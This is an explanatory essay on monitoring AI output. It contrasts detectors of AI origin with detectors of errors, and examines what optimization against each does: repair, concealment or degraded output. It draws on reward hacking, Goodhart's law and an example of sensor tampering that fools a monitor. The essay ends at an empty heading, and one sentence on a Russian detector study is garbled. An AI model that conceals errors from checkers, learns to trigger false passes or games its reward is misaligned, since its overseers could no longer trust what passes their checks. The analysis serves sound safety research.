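# Detecting AI origin versus detecting errors as monitoring targets under optimization pressure

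## Two questions a monitor can ask

A monitor scores output from an AI system, or from somebody who may have used one, and flags whatever scores too high. Some monitors, such as the AI-text detectors that teachers and editors use, look for signs that an AI wrote a document. Others, such as fact-checkers, software tests and lie detectors, look for something wrong in the document, whoever wrote it. Writers who want to avoid a flag adapt to both kinds of monitor, and so do AI models trained to pass a check.

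On July 15, 2015, the Associated Press published an automated report on Netflix's quarterly results, which included the claim that "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". The stock had in fact more than doubled, as Business Insider's *Humans* (2015) pointed out. Netflix had just split its shares seven for one, which cut the price of each share to about a seventh, and the report compared the new price with the old one. Multiplying the new price, 29% of its January level, by seven gives 203%, which is consistent with the stock having more than doubled.

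The AP's Netflix earnings report was, loosely speaking, written by an AI. The AP used software from a company called Automated Insights, years before today's language models, and disclosed this in a notice at the foot of the report. The report was also wrong, as anyone with the price history and news of the stock split could show. Neither fact establishes the other. An AP executive said that day in Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* that the agency did not yet know the source of the error, and the software may simply have received bad numbers. A human-written AP story about the same results also got the split wrong. It placed the split in the previous week, although post-split trading began that Wednesday, and was reissued as Liedtke's *Correction*.

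### Four combinations

Origin and error vary independently, so there are four cases. Most automated earnings stories are presumably in the AI-written and correct group. Poynter (2015), relaying a press release from the software's maker, reported that the AP was producing 3,000 a quarter by January 2015, with "far fewer errors" than human journalists made. A single page can contain two cases. In March 2025, Bloomberg ran a correct article on President Trump's car tariffs under an AI-written summary that got the timing of a broader tariff wrong, as Roush (2025) recounts in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*.

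The same grid appears in disaster research, where rescue services search social media for reports of who needs help. The right-hand column below follows *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), which treats provenance and truthfulness as related but distinct.

| | In the news | In a disaster feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI and right | A routine automated AP earnings story | An AI system accurately restates an official warning |
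| AI and wrong | The AP's automated Netflix report | A model-written post invents trapped residents at a plausible address |
| Human and right | Bloomberg's article on the car tariffs | A resident posts a real request for rescue |
| Human and wrong | The AP's bylined story with the misdated split | A person passes on a false rumour |

Experiments that ask people whether an article is "real or fake" blur this grid. A machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, but a reader with only those two buttons has no way to record that. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, therefore gave their participants separate sliders, one running from certainly machine to certainly human and another from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. (About 98% of their news fragments came from machines, so the human half of the design is thin.)

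The label "right" in the table is provisional. In September 2026 *Science* removed an article whose author had impersonated a freelance journalist and had apparently used AI. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, the editors had so far found "no specific errors", but they had found that two of the quotations came from other writers' earlier stories. Whether that makes the article wrong depends on the standard applied.

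### Provenance and defect

Provenance is where an output came from, which here mainly means whether an AI system produced it. If a person and a model write the same sentence word for word, the two copies differ in provenance, but a reader can't tell them apart. Rewriting an output doesn't erase its history, so a paraphrase of a machine-written paragraph is still derived from machine-written text.

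When a person and an AI both contribute to a text, whether it counts as AI-written depends on the rule used. Zhou and Zhan class a human post as human even after a language model has corrected its spelling and grammar, and class a post as AI when a model composed it from a list of verified facts. Tobitt reports that the Australian news site Crikey drew the line elsewhere, taking down a contributor's articles although the contributor described using ChatGPT only for proofreading, subheadings and some phrasing. In *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*, a *Fortune* editor who drafts news with AI told Simon and Adami that his boss estimates most of his stories are "at least 50% me". Classing those stories would require a rule for how much AI involvement makes a text AI-written.

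A defect is something wrong with the output itself, such as a false claim, code that does not do its job, or a deceptive answer. Whether an output is wrong depends on how it compares with something else. For the Netflix figure, that is the record of share prices, and for a program, it is the specification. Code that sorts a list from high to low contains no false statement, but it is defective if the customer asked for low to high.

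Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knows. An editor who knew about the split and printed the 71% anyway would have been lying, whereas software working from a stale price would have made a mistake, even though the printed sentence is the same. Deception, like provenance, therefore depends on facts about the speaker, while a plain factual error does not. In October 2024 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact changed £13.9 billion to £13.4 billion in an article on the public finances. Its *Corrections Log* does not identify who or what had drafted the article, and nobody needed to know that to correct the figure.

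### Scores, thresholds and error rates

From here on, a monitor is any procedure that scores an output and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. A provenance monitor targets AI origin, and a defect monitor targets error. The same few statistics describe both. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) presents them for AI-text detectors, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be machine-made.

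Suppose a detector gives five human texts scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five AI texts scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags one human text and misses one AI text. Its false positive rate (the share of human texts it flags) and its false negative rate (the share of AI texts it misses) are both 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 eliminates the false positive, but the detector then misses two AI texts. Any choice of threshold involves this tradeoff. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, say 0.5%, set the threshold to stay under that cap, and then compare detectors by how many AI texts they still catch.

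AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a monitor's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor gives a random item it should flag a higher score than a random item it shouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten texts make 25 pairs of one AI text and one human text. The AI text has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

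Now suppose that the four texts scoring 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 contain factual errors and the other six are correct. Humans wrote two of the four, and AI wrote the other two. Pairing each text that has an error with each correct text gives 24 pairs, and the text with the error scores higher in 12 of them. The detector's AUROC as a monitor of error is therefore exactly 0.5 on the same scores, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which target it refers to.

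A false positive rate is the share of honest work that a detector flags, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that most flagged work is dishonest. For example, a school might check 1,000 honest essays and 20 machine-written ones with a detector that catches every machine-written essay and has a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag 30 essays, including 10 by students who did nothing wrong.

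### The evidence each question takes

The cheapest evidence of origin is the text alone. Detectors look for statistical regularities in it, such as how predictable a language model finds each word. What they pick up may not be authorship, however. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, concludes that *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026)

 describes its detector literally: a change of formatting, with the words untouched, flipped the decision.

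Stronger evidence of origin depends on information outside the text. A model's provider can embed a watermark, a statistical signal that only the holder of a secret key can test for, or keep a log of what the model produced. OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets to an Iranian operation because the operators had used ChatGPT accounts, which the outlets' editors could not inspect. Editors rely on more ordinary clues. Tobitt notes that the Mississippi Free Press grew suspicious of a columnist when an invoice arrived under a different name.

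Detecting errors requires different evidence from detecting AI origin. A factual claim has to be checked against outside sources, and the check can fail even with those sources available. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes an AI-made version of a *Sacramento Bee* story in which one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The original story's reporters reviewed the new version and missed the error. The publisher says an editor found the attribution unclear. For software, the evidence comes from running it. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) discuss fluent reports of security flaws that do not exist. They urge maintainers to treat each report as a hypothesis to verify, since good prose no longer indicates careful work.

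Showing that a statement is a lie requires evidence of what the speaker knew. With an AI model, researchers can look for that evidence in its internal states, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, by training a second program to detect patterns that accompany false statements. This requires access to the internal states, which ordinary readers of the model's answers don't have.

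### Who optimizes, and how

Optimization pressure is any process that selects or trains outputs to pass a monitor. A student can apply it by hand, pasting an essay into a detector and rewording it until the score drops, or can pay for a "humanizer", a tool that does the rewording. A publisher may want cheap machine-written articles to pass for journalism. Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, admitted using bylines that matched no real person and some invented credentials, after the news site Futurism investigated its AI-generated articles. A propagandist needs editors to believe the author is real, and the Iranian operation used seven fake bylines. Both the publisher and the propagandist would gain from tuning text against a detector, though neither case shows anyone doing so.

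Developers apply far more pressure, and usually for a better reason, since they want models that make fewer errors. Their main tool is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. When a defect monitor supplies the reward, it acts as a verifier. For instance, it might give 1 to code that passes its tests and 0 to code that fails.

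Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the answers the trained model now gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Training then aims for the highest value of

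average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is a number that the developer picks. The best solution gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give answer A, which passes the monitor and earns 1, and answer B, which fails and earns 0. With β at 2, the ideal trained model gives A 62% of the time. This rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. Real training only approximates these figures. Developers use the penalty to keep the model's language intact and to limit reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the true objective stagnates or falls. But the formula favors A because of its higher reward, whether or not A is actually the better answer.

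None of this requires the model to have a motive, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. A model that can work out how it is scored could also choose its answers to score well, and some of the optimization pressure would then come from the model itself.

Suppose one person revises the AP's Netflix report until it passes an AI-text detector, and another revises it until it passes a fact-checker. The rest of this discussion examines what a reader can conclude from each result, and which target, AI origin or error, remains informative after people or training have optimized against it, and under what conditions.

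## When AI origin stands in for error, and when origin is what matters

AI origin is a useful sign of error only where AI text is wrong more often than other text. The AP's automated earnings stories contained far fewer errors than its journalists' stories, according to the maker of the software that produced them. If so, an editor who looked for errors by singling out the machine-written stories would have been checking the more accurate ones. In 2019, when researchers set out to catch fake news by its machine origin, it was reasonable to assume that AI text was more often false, since few people besides propagandists seemed likely to want whole articles from a language model.

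### Catching fake news by its machine origin

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presents Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a headline, date and news site supplied by the user, and invents an author for it. In one example, the headline is "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Crowd workers rated articles for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave human-written propaganda an average of 2.19 and Grover's rewrites of it 2.42.

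The researchers then tested classifiers as a defense. They described the task as sorting real news from fake, but the labels in their experiment were "Human" and "Machine". They trained each classifier on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on an evenly split set of new articles, where guessing would score 50%. The best existing model reached 73% accuracy, and Grover, converted into a classifier, reached 92%.

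The way Grover picks words explains much of that success. It draws each word only from the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of, say, 96%. Human writers occasionally use a word outside that group. If each word a person wrote independently had a 96% chance of being in the group, only about one in 700 million 500-word articles would have no words outside it. An article with no such words was therefore probably written by Grover, whether its story is true or false.

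Zellers and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that their classifiers relied on "distributional features rather than evidence", and that machines can also produce truthful news. Some sites in their own data used templates to do so. They wanted humans to stay involved because a platform might otherwise flag real news as machine-made. They also believed that people still wrote most online disinformation, and a perfect Human-or-Machine classifier would let all of that through.

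### True and false text from the same model

People tend to write differently when they lie, so stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can catch some human deception. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster et al. (2020) argued that language models lack this giveaway, because a model's style stays the same whether its user wants truth or falsehood. To test this, they built two datasets that included both true and false machine-written text.

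For the first, they took CNN articles that came with questions and answers, deleted the sentence containing an answer, added the question at the end and had Grover write a one-sentence reply. One article described President Cristina Fernandez of Argentina defending a tax on grain exports. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, Grover named Hilda Duhalde, one of the president's opponents. Annotators discarded the nonsensical replies (29%) and labeled the rest true or false. This separated the true replies that a responsible user of an autocomplete tool would keep from the false ones that a propagandist would keep.

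For the second dataset, they edited *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting the same number of negations elsewhere, where the language model GPT-2 rated them most plausible. In a report on Betsy DeVos's confirmation hearing, a senator's "It's federal law" became "It's not federal law".

They then retrained the Grover classifier on examples of each kind of manipulation and ran separate tests in which it only had to recognize machine-written text.

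| What the classifier had to tell apart | Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News articles with one machine-written sentence added, and human-written ones | Origin | 95% |
| Whole texts by GPT-2, and human-written ones | Origin | 94% |
| Grover's answers, and human answers | Origin | 83% |
| Grover's false answers, and its true ones | Truth | 71% |
| Articles with ten negations changed, and the originals | Truth | 65% |
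| Articles with two negations changed, and the originals | Truth | 53% |

Comparing 95% with 71% exaggerates the gap between detecting origin and detecting falsehood, because the two figures come from different tasks. On the question-answering task alone, the classifier scored 83% on origin and 71% on truth. The human answers in that task were phrases copied from the article, while Grover wrote new sentences, which may have made origin easier to spot. Answer length inflated the 71%. A single false statement made a whole answer count as false, so false answers were longer, and a classifier that looked only at length scored 56%. On false answers of ten words or fewer, Grover's accuracy fell to 62%.

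With two negations changed, the classifier did little better than chance, though some of the altered articles may not have been false. Human readers given the same task, with the negations highlighted, caught only 59% of the altered articles. The researchers checked the ones readers had missed and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in 60% of them.

Two volunteers also judged about 100 of Grover's answers. The first worked without outside sources and had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.68, just below the classifier's 0.71. The second could look things up and scored 0.84. The difference between them is weak evidence that checking facts works better than judging style, because the second volunteer may have been better at the task.

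### What later fake-news detectors picked up

Later researchers trained detectors directly on the labels "real" and "fake", and found that the detectors could still rely on origin. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained standard text classifiers on true human articles, false human articles and false ChatGPT articles, mostly celebrity gossip. One classifier, RoBERTa-Large, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fabrications and 78% of the human ones, but accepted only 24% of true articles as real after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. Every AI text in its training data had been false, so it could use AI style as a shortcut for detecting falsehood. Adding true paraphrases to the training data raised the acceptance rate to 91% and also improved detection of human-written fakes.

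The bias therefore depends on the training data and can reverse. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) varied the mix of human-written and AI-written articles used for training. When all the true training articles were AI paraphrases and all the false ones were human-written, the detector caught 4% of AI-written false articles. Making a third of the false training articles AI-written raised this to 98%.

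One of their results seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' findings. A detector trained only on true and false human articles separated true from false AI articles almost as well as it did human ones. If AI text had a single style regardless of truth, this shouldn't have worked. A likely explanation is that ChatGPT wrote the true articles by paraphrasing existing ones and the false articles by inventing stories from a title and description. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) found visible differences in vocabulary between several ways of generating news, which fits this explanation. In Schuster and colleagues' study, the same model produced true and false answers by doing the same task, and style revealed much less about which were true.

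The premise that writing style reveals when humans are lying is also shaky. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which style features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but separated fake news from real news poorly (F1 of 0.46).

### What a perfect origin flag is worth

Even a detector that perfectly separates AI text from human text may be a weak indicator of error. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of AI texts and 5% of human texts contain an error. In a batch of 1,000 texts, 100 of them written by AI, 20 AI texts and 45 human texts contain errors, so a text picked at random has a 6.5% chance of containing one. If the detector flags the text as AI, that chance rises to 20%, about 3.1 times as high.

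If AI wrote 900 of the 1,000, there are 180 faulty AI texts and 5 faulty human ones. A random text now has an 18.5% chance of containing an error, and the flag still raises it to 20%, which is only a 1.08-fold increase. In general, if AI texts are r times as likely to be wrong as human texts, and AI wrote a share s of all texts, a flag multiplies the chance of error by

r / (1 + s(r − 1)).

With r = 4, as in the example, the multiplier falls from nearly 4 when AI text is rare to 1 when AI writes everything.

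The actual share of AI text varies widely by source. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over English-language web pages. It flagged 10% of pages collected in July 2026, over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, and about 1% of 2026 pages on .edu and .gov sites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) covered all languages and estimated about 24% for August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. They also cite a summer 2025 audit of American newspapers that found AI use in roughly 9% of articles. The marketing firm Graphite puts the share at about half for newly published online articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). These counts differ in whether they include text that AI only edited.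 The table combines some of them with the invented error rates.

| Share of AI text | Where a share like this occurs | Texts with an error | A flag multiplies the chance of error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | .edu and .gov pages | 5.2% | 3.9 |
| 10% | English-language web pages (Pew) | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| 24% | Web pages in all languages | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| 50% | New online articles | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| 90% | A possible future | 18.5% | 1.08 |

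The last row may be plausible for news. Preslav Nakov, who worked on both of the ChatGPT detector studies, said in MBZUAI's *Facts and fabrications* (2024) that one can imagine machines writing "the vast majority of real news". The web as a whole is also moving toward that row. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

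The flag loses value even though nobody has tried to evade it. When AI wrote 90% of the texts, an editor who checks every flagged text has to check 900 out of 1,000, which saves little work. Flagged texts are still four times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, but the editor now learns more from a human verdict than from a flag. In the 90% batch, learning that a human wrote a text lowers its chance of error from 18.5% to 5%, compared with a drop from 6.5% to 5% in the 10% batch.

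All of this assumes that AI text is wrong more often than human text. If both had the same error rate, a flag for AI origin would not help an editor find errors, whatever the share of AI text. If AI text were more accurate, flagged text would be less likely to be wrong than unflagged text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between a month's AI share and its rate of false statements (−0.19, p = 0.27) in samples of new websites from 33 months between 2022 and 2025, although three-quarters of the Americans surveyed for the paper thought the spread of AI text was exposing them to more falsehoods.

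This doesn't show that the two rates are equal. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that the fact-checking covered only about 250 websites (about eight a month if spread evenly) and only those claims that someone could clearly refute. An editor who assumes a fourfold difference in error rates would still need to check it for the texts at hand, and the error rates of AI models change with each new version.

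### Where the origin is itself the wrong

A product review can be accurate in every detail and still be fake. "The battery lasts two days and the strap is comfortable" may be true of a watch, but if the seller had a language model write it, it doesn't describe a customer's experience. Testing the battery wouldn't reveal this. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) recounts earlier research showing that GPT-2 could produce deceptive reviews and that Grover couldn't reliably detect them.

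Grassroots campaigns raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a regulator receives 5,000 letters opposing a new rule, all free of factual errors. The letters matter because they suggest that 5,000 people cared enough to write. If one lobbyist generated them all, that suggestion is false, but fact-checking the letters won't reveal it. An investigator has to establish where the letters came from. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) attempts this for an AI-driven influence campaign by reconstructing how its operators generated the text.

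Impersonation is the case for which Schuster and colleagues themselves recommended origin detection. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) recounts that the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* published an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher that was written entirely by a chatbot, and that his family sued. Even if every statement about Schumacher's career had been accurate, the interview would still have been a fraud, because he never gave it. Readers are poorly placed to notice this themselves. When Loth and colleagues asked participants to judge who had written news, they found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine-written news.

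Credit for authorship also depends on origin. A university that awards a doctorate for a proof needs to know whether the candidate found it, even if the proof is correct. Origin matters in peer review too, because a journal asks for a particular expert's judgment, and a chatbot's report isn't that, even if it is sound. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites a *Nature* report of a major AI conference flooded with reviews written entirely by AI.

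A fact-check of the text can't replace a check on its origin in any of these cases, but a verdict of "AI" or "human" doesn't fully settle them either. A journalist who invented the Schumacher interview without AI would have committed the same fraud, and sellers could pay people to write fake reviews long before they could use GPT-2. A real customer might also use a chatbot to tidy up an honest review. The shopper, the regulator and the university need to know whether the text really comes from the person it is attributed to, and AI involvement is only evidence about that. It is often good evidence, because using a model is now the cheapest way to produce text in somebody else's name.

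Developers who collect training data care about AI origin itself. Language models learn largely from web text, and researchers worry about "model collapse", in which models deteriorate as they train on earlier models' output. This can happen even if every sentence is true, because a model that favors likely words and common ideas produces text in which rare ones are scarcer, so its successor has fewer of them to learn from. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated and AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were.

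But the case for excluding AI text is not absolute. Dolezal and colleagues note that the later stages of training already rely mostly on new data that developers deliberately generate. They also consider it an open question whether the deterioration occurs when the text comes from many different models rather than only from a model's own predecessors. If the real concern is variety, then origin is a stand-in here too, and a developer could try to measure variety directly.

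### A correct essay handed in as a student's own

Suppose a student hands in an AI-written history essay as their own work, and every date is right, every source exists and the argument is sound. A fact-checker would rightly pass it. Nobody would object if the teacher had handed out the same essay as a model answer, and the student would deserve a high mark if they had written it unaided. The text is the same in each case, so the problem with the submission must be where the text came from.

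The student's name at the top of an AI-written essay can be counted as an error, because handing in the essay amounts to claiming "I wrote this". But a fact-checker can't find that error with only the essay and a library. Showing that the claim is false takes evidence about who wrote the essay, such as drafts, chat logs or a comparison with the student's other work.

Errors can sometimes be evidence of AI origin. A teacher who finds an invented reference has some reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote the essay. But this method only catches AI essays that contain mistakes, so it will miss more of them as models improve.

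Detecting AI text by its style can work better, at least when nobody is trying to disguise it. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) used counts of grammatical features to compare student reports from before large language models existed with reports written by AI and by experts. The classifier was right on 99.5% of new documents and didn't mistake any of the student reports in the test for AI text. These results don't show how well detectors do on more varied writing or after deliberate rewording.

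But even with a perfect detector, the teacher wouldn't know whether this student can put together such an argument. An essay bought from a graduate student would pass, though the student would have learned just as little. And many teachers would be pleased if the student had used a chatbot to understand the period and then written the essay alone. To test the student's ability directly, the teacher could ask the student to make the argument again in person, without the chatbot, and then check it for errors, knowing whose work it was.

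## What optimizing against a monitor does: repair, concealment or degraded output

Getting an output past a monitor is an optimization problem. Let U(y) be how well an output y serves the user's aim, m(y) the monitor's score, and t the threshold for a flag. The task is to maximize U(y) subject to m(y) < t. Any change that lowers the score below t satisfies this constraint.

### Three ways to pass

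The AP published an automated report that Netflix shares had fallen 71%, when they had more than doubled. Suppose an editor revises that claim until a fact-checking program accepts it. Accounting for the stock split and writing that the shares had more than doubled would be repair, because it removes the error. If the program checks only figures, it might also accept "Netflix shares have tumbled this year", which would be concealment because the sentence is still false. The editor could instead write "Netflix shares have moved this year", which would be degraded output because it is true but useless to an investor.

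Training can degrade output too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy during training, while its answers grew by 86 words and gained citations and legalese.

If the editor has to satisfy an AI-text detector instead, rewording the report doesn't repair it, because the report is still machine-written. Repair would require a person to write a new report. A revision that only lowers the detector's score is concealment in this sense, even if the editor just wanted better prose.

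Researchers who study how people respond to automated decisions make a similar distinction between gaming and improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as the average change in people's true quality caused by their response to a decision rule. In its example, a company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without getting better.

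### The case for targeting error

The first of four premises in the argument for monitoring error instead of origin is that a user can usually choose among many equally useful outputs that don't look AI-made. A history essay, for example, can be written in countless ways whether or not it is correct. The user can therefore pass an origin monitor with little loss of usefulness, but rephrasing the output doesn't correct its errors because the claims stay the same.

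But an origin monitor can also change what people do before there is any text to score. A student who expects evasion to be more work than the essay may write the essay themselves. Miller and colleagues show how this can happen in a small model where effort raises skill and skill raises a test score, but the decision depends only on the score, which people can also inflate directly. Whether they make the effort depends on one parameter, which is negative if effort makes a higher score easier to reach. At −0.5, average skill rises by half a unit, and at 0 people only inflate the score. So the premise fails where evasion is difficult, but it probably holds where a humanizer can rewrite an essay in a minute.

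The next premise concerns an ideal defect monitor, which flags every wrong output and no right one. Optimization can't find a wrong output that passes such a monitor, because there are none, so a wrong output needs repair. (A blank page contains no false claims, so the definition of "wrong" has to cover uselessness as well.)

Even an exact monitor can only check work against the standard it was given. The proof checker Lean is about as exact as any monitor, but Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that it certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone who wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might mistakenly formalize the claim that some even number above 2 is. Lean would then correctly accept "4 = 2 + 2" as a proof.

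Some inexactness in a defect monitor is harmless, so the argument goes too far in assuming, as a general rule, that pressure on an inexact monitor finds wrong outputs that pass as well as right ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is always three points too high still ranks outputs correctly. Random mistakes also do less damage than their frequency suggests. If a checker passes 5% of wrong answers by chance, training has no reason to favor any particular kind of wrong answer. But if it passes wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, a model can learn to use that phrase. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false passes that a model can learn to trigger can make its progress stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

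A monitor's random errors still help anyone who can resubmit the same wrong answer. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the answer has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

It follows from the other premises that the advantage of a defect monitor depends on whether repair is easier than concealment. "Easier" means less work for a person, but for a model in training it depends on how often the model already produces each kind of answer and how reliably each earns a reward. Whether training against a lie detector produces honesty or evasion depends on the same comparison.

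Some defects, however, are impossible to check in time. A forecast for 2050 may be wrong, and a plan may have side effects that appear only after years. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a harder case, in which someone tampers with sensors so that every reading looks the way it would if all were well. A monitor that receives only the readings rewards good outcomes and faked ones alike, so repair gets no more reward than concealment. ARC has been looking for ways to tell the two kinds of outcome apart by the mechanisms that produce the readings.

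### A worked example

Suppose a generator gets 30% of its answers wrong, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 right ones and 15 wrong ones pass, so 2.2% of the passed answers are wrong. If optimization raises the pass rate of wrong answers to 50%, 150 wrong ones pass, and 18% of the passed answers are wrong. An origin monitor whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so 30% of what it passes is wrong, with or without optimization.

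This calculation leaves out repair, the possibility that training against the checker also makes the generator more accurate. The next table includes cases in which the generator's error rate falls to 10%.

| What optimization does | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that pass | Passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Concealment only | 30% | 50% | 18% |
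| Repair only | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |

In the last row, the generator makes a third as many errors as before, but a passed answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong. If half of all wrong answers still pass, the generator's error rate would have to fall to about 4% to bring the share of passed answers that are wrong back to 2.2%. Even in the worst row, that share is lower than the origin monitor's 30%. The checker loses all its advantage only if wrong answers pass as often as right ones.

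If people discard each rejected answer and draw a new one, 2.2% of the passed answers are wrong however many draws it takes, because the generator hasn't changed. This assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the generator always gets a question wrong, drawing until an answer passes always delivers a wrong one. Editing each rejected answer until it passes, or training the generator on the verdicts, can change how often wrong answers pass. This is a reason to keep some checks out of training and use them only for a final test. The forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues for deciding this check by check, since some are more useful in training and others in reserve.

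### How strict a definition of reward hacking should be

A monitor might be inexact and still safe if it ignored only unimportant details. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They consider a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about, and policies, which are rules for how a system behaves. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

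J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the measured reward and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it favors cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another on that proxy while being worth less to the owner.

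If the robot can act at random, this safety disappears. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on the two-room proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, which scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when policies can randomize, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

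This standard is demanding because a single bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the original policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition, hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the original policy. This definition fits monitors better because a checker can be worth using if it improves a model overall, even if it lets some wrong answers through.

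### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens.

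Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If a score is true quality plus random noise, the top-scoring items tend to have both high quality and noise that raised their scores, so their quality is lower than their scores suggest. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variances, on average only half of an item's margin above the mean score reflects higher quality. Selecting items with higher scores still yields better items on average.

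In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse beyond it. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to track, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Rewording an AI essay to lower its detector score is another example. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

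How far quality can fall under selection depends partly on how extreme the scoring errors can be. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that if quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more, quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation between score and quality among the top items shrinks to zero. They also construct a case in which huge errors are relatively common and tend to accompany low quality, so stricter selection drives quality to its minimum. A monitor with a small average error can therefore still fail badly under pressure if its rare errors are large enough.

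### Best-of-n selection

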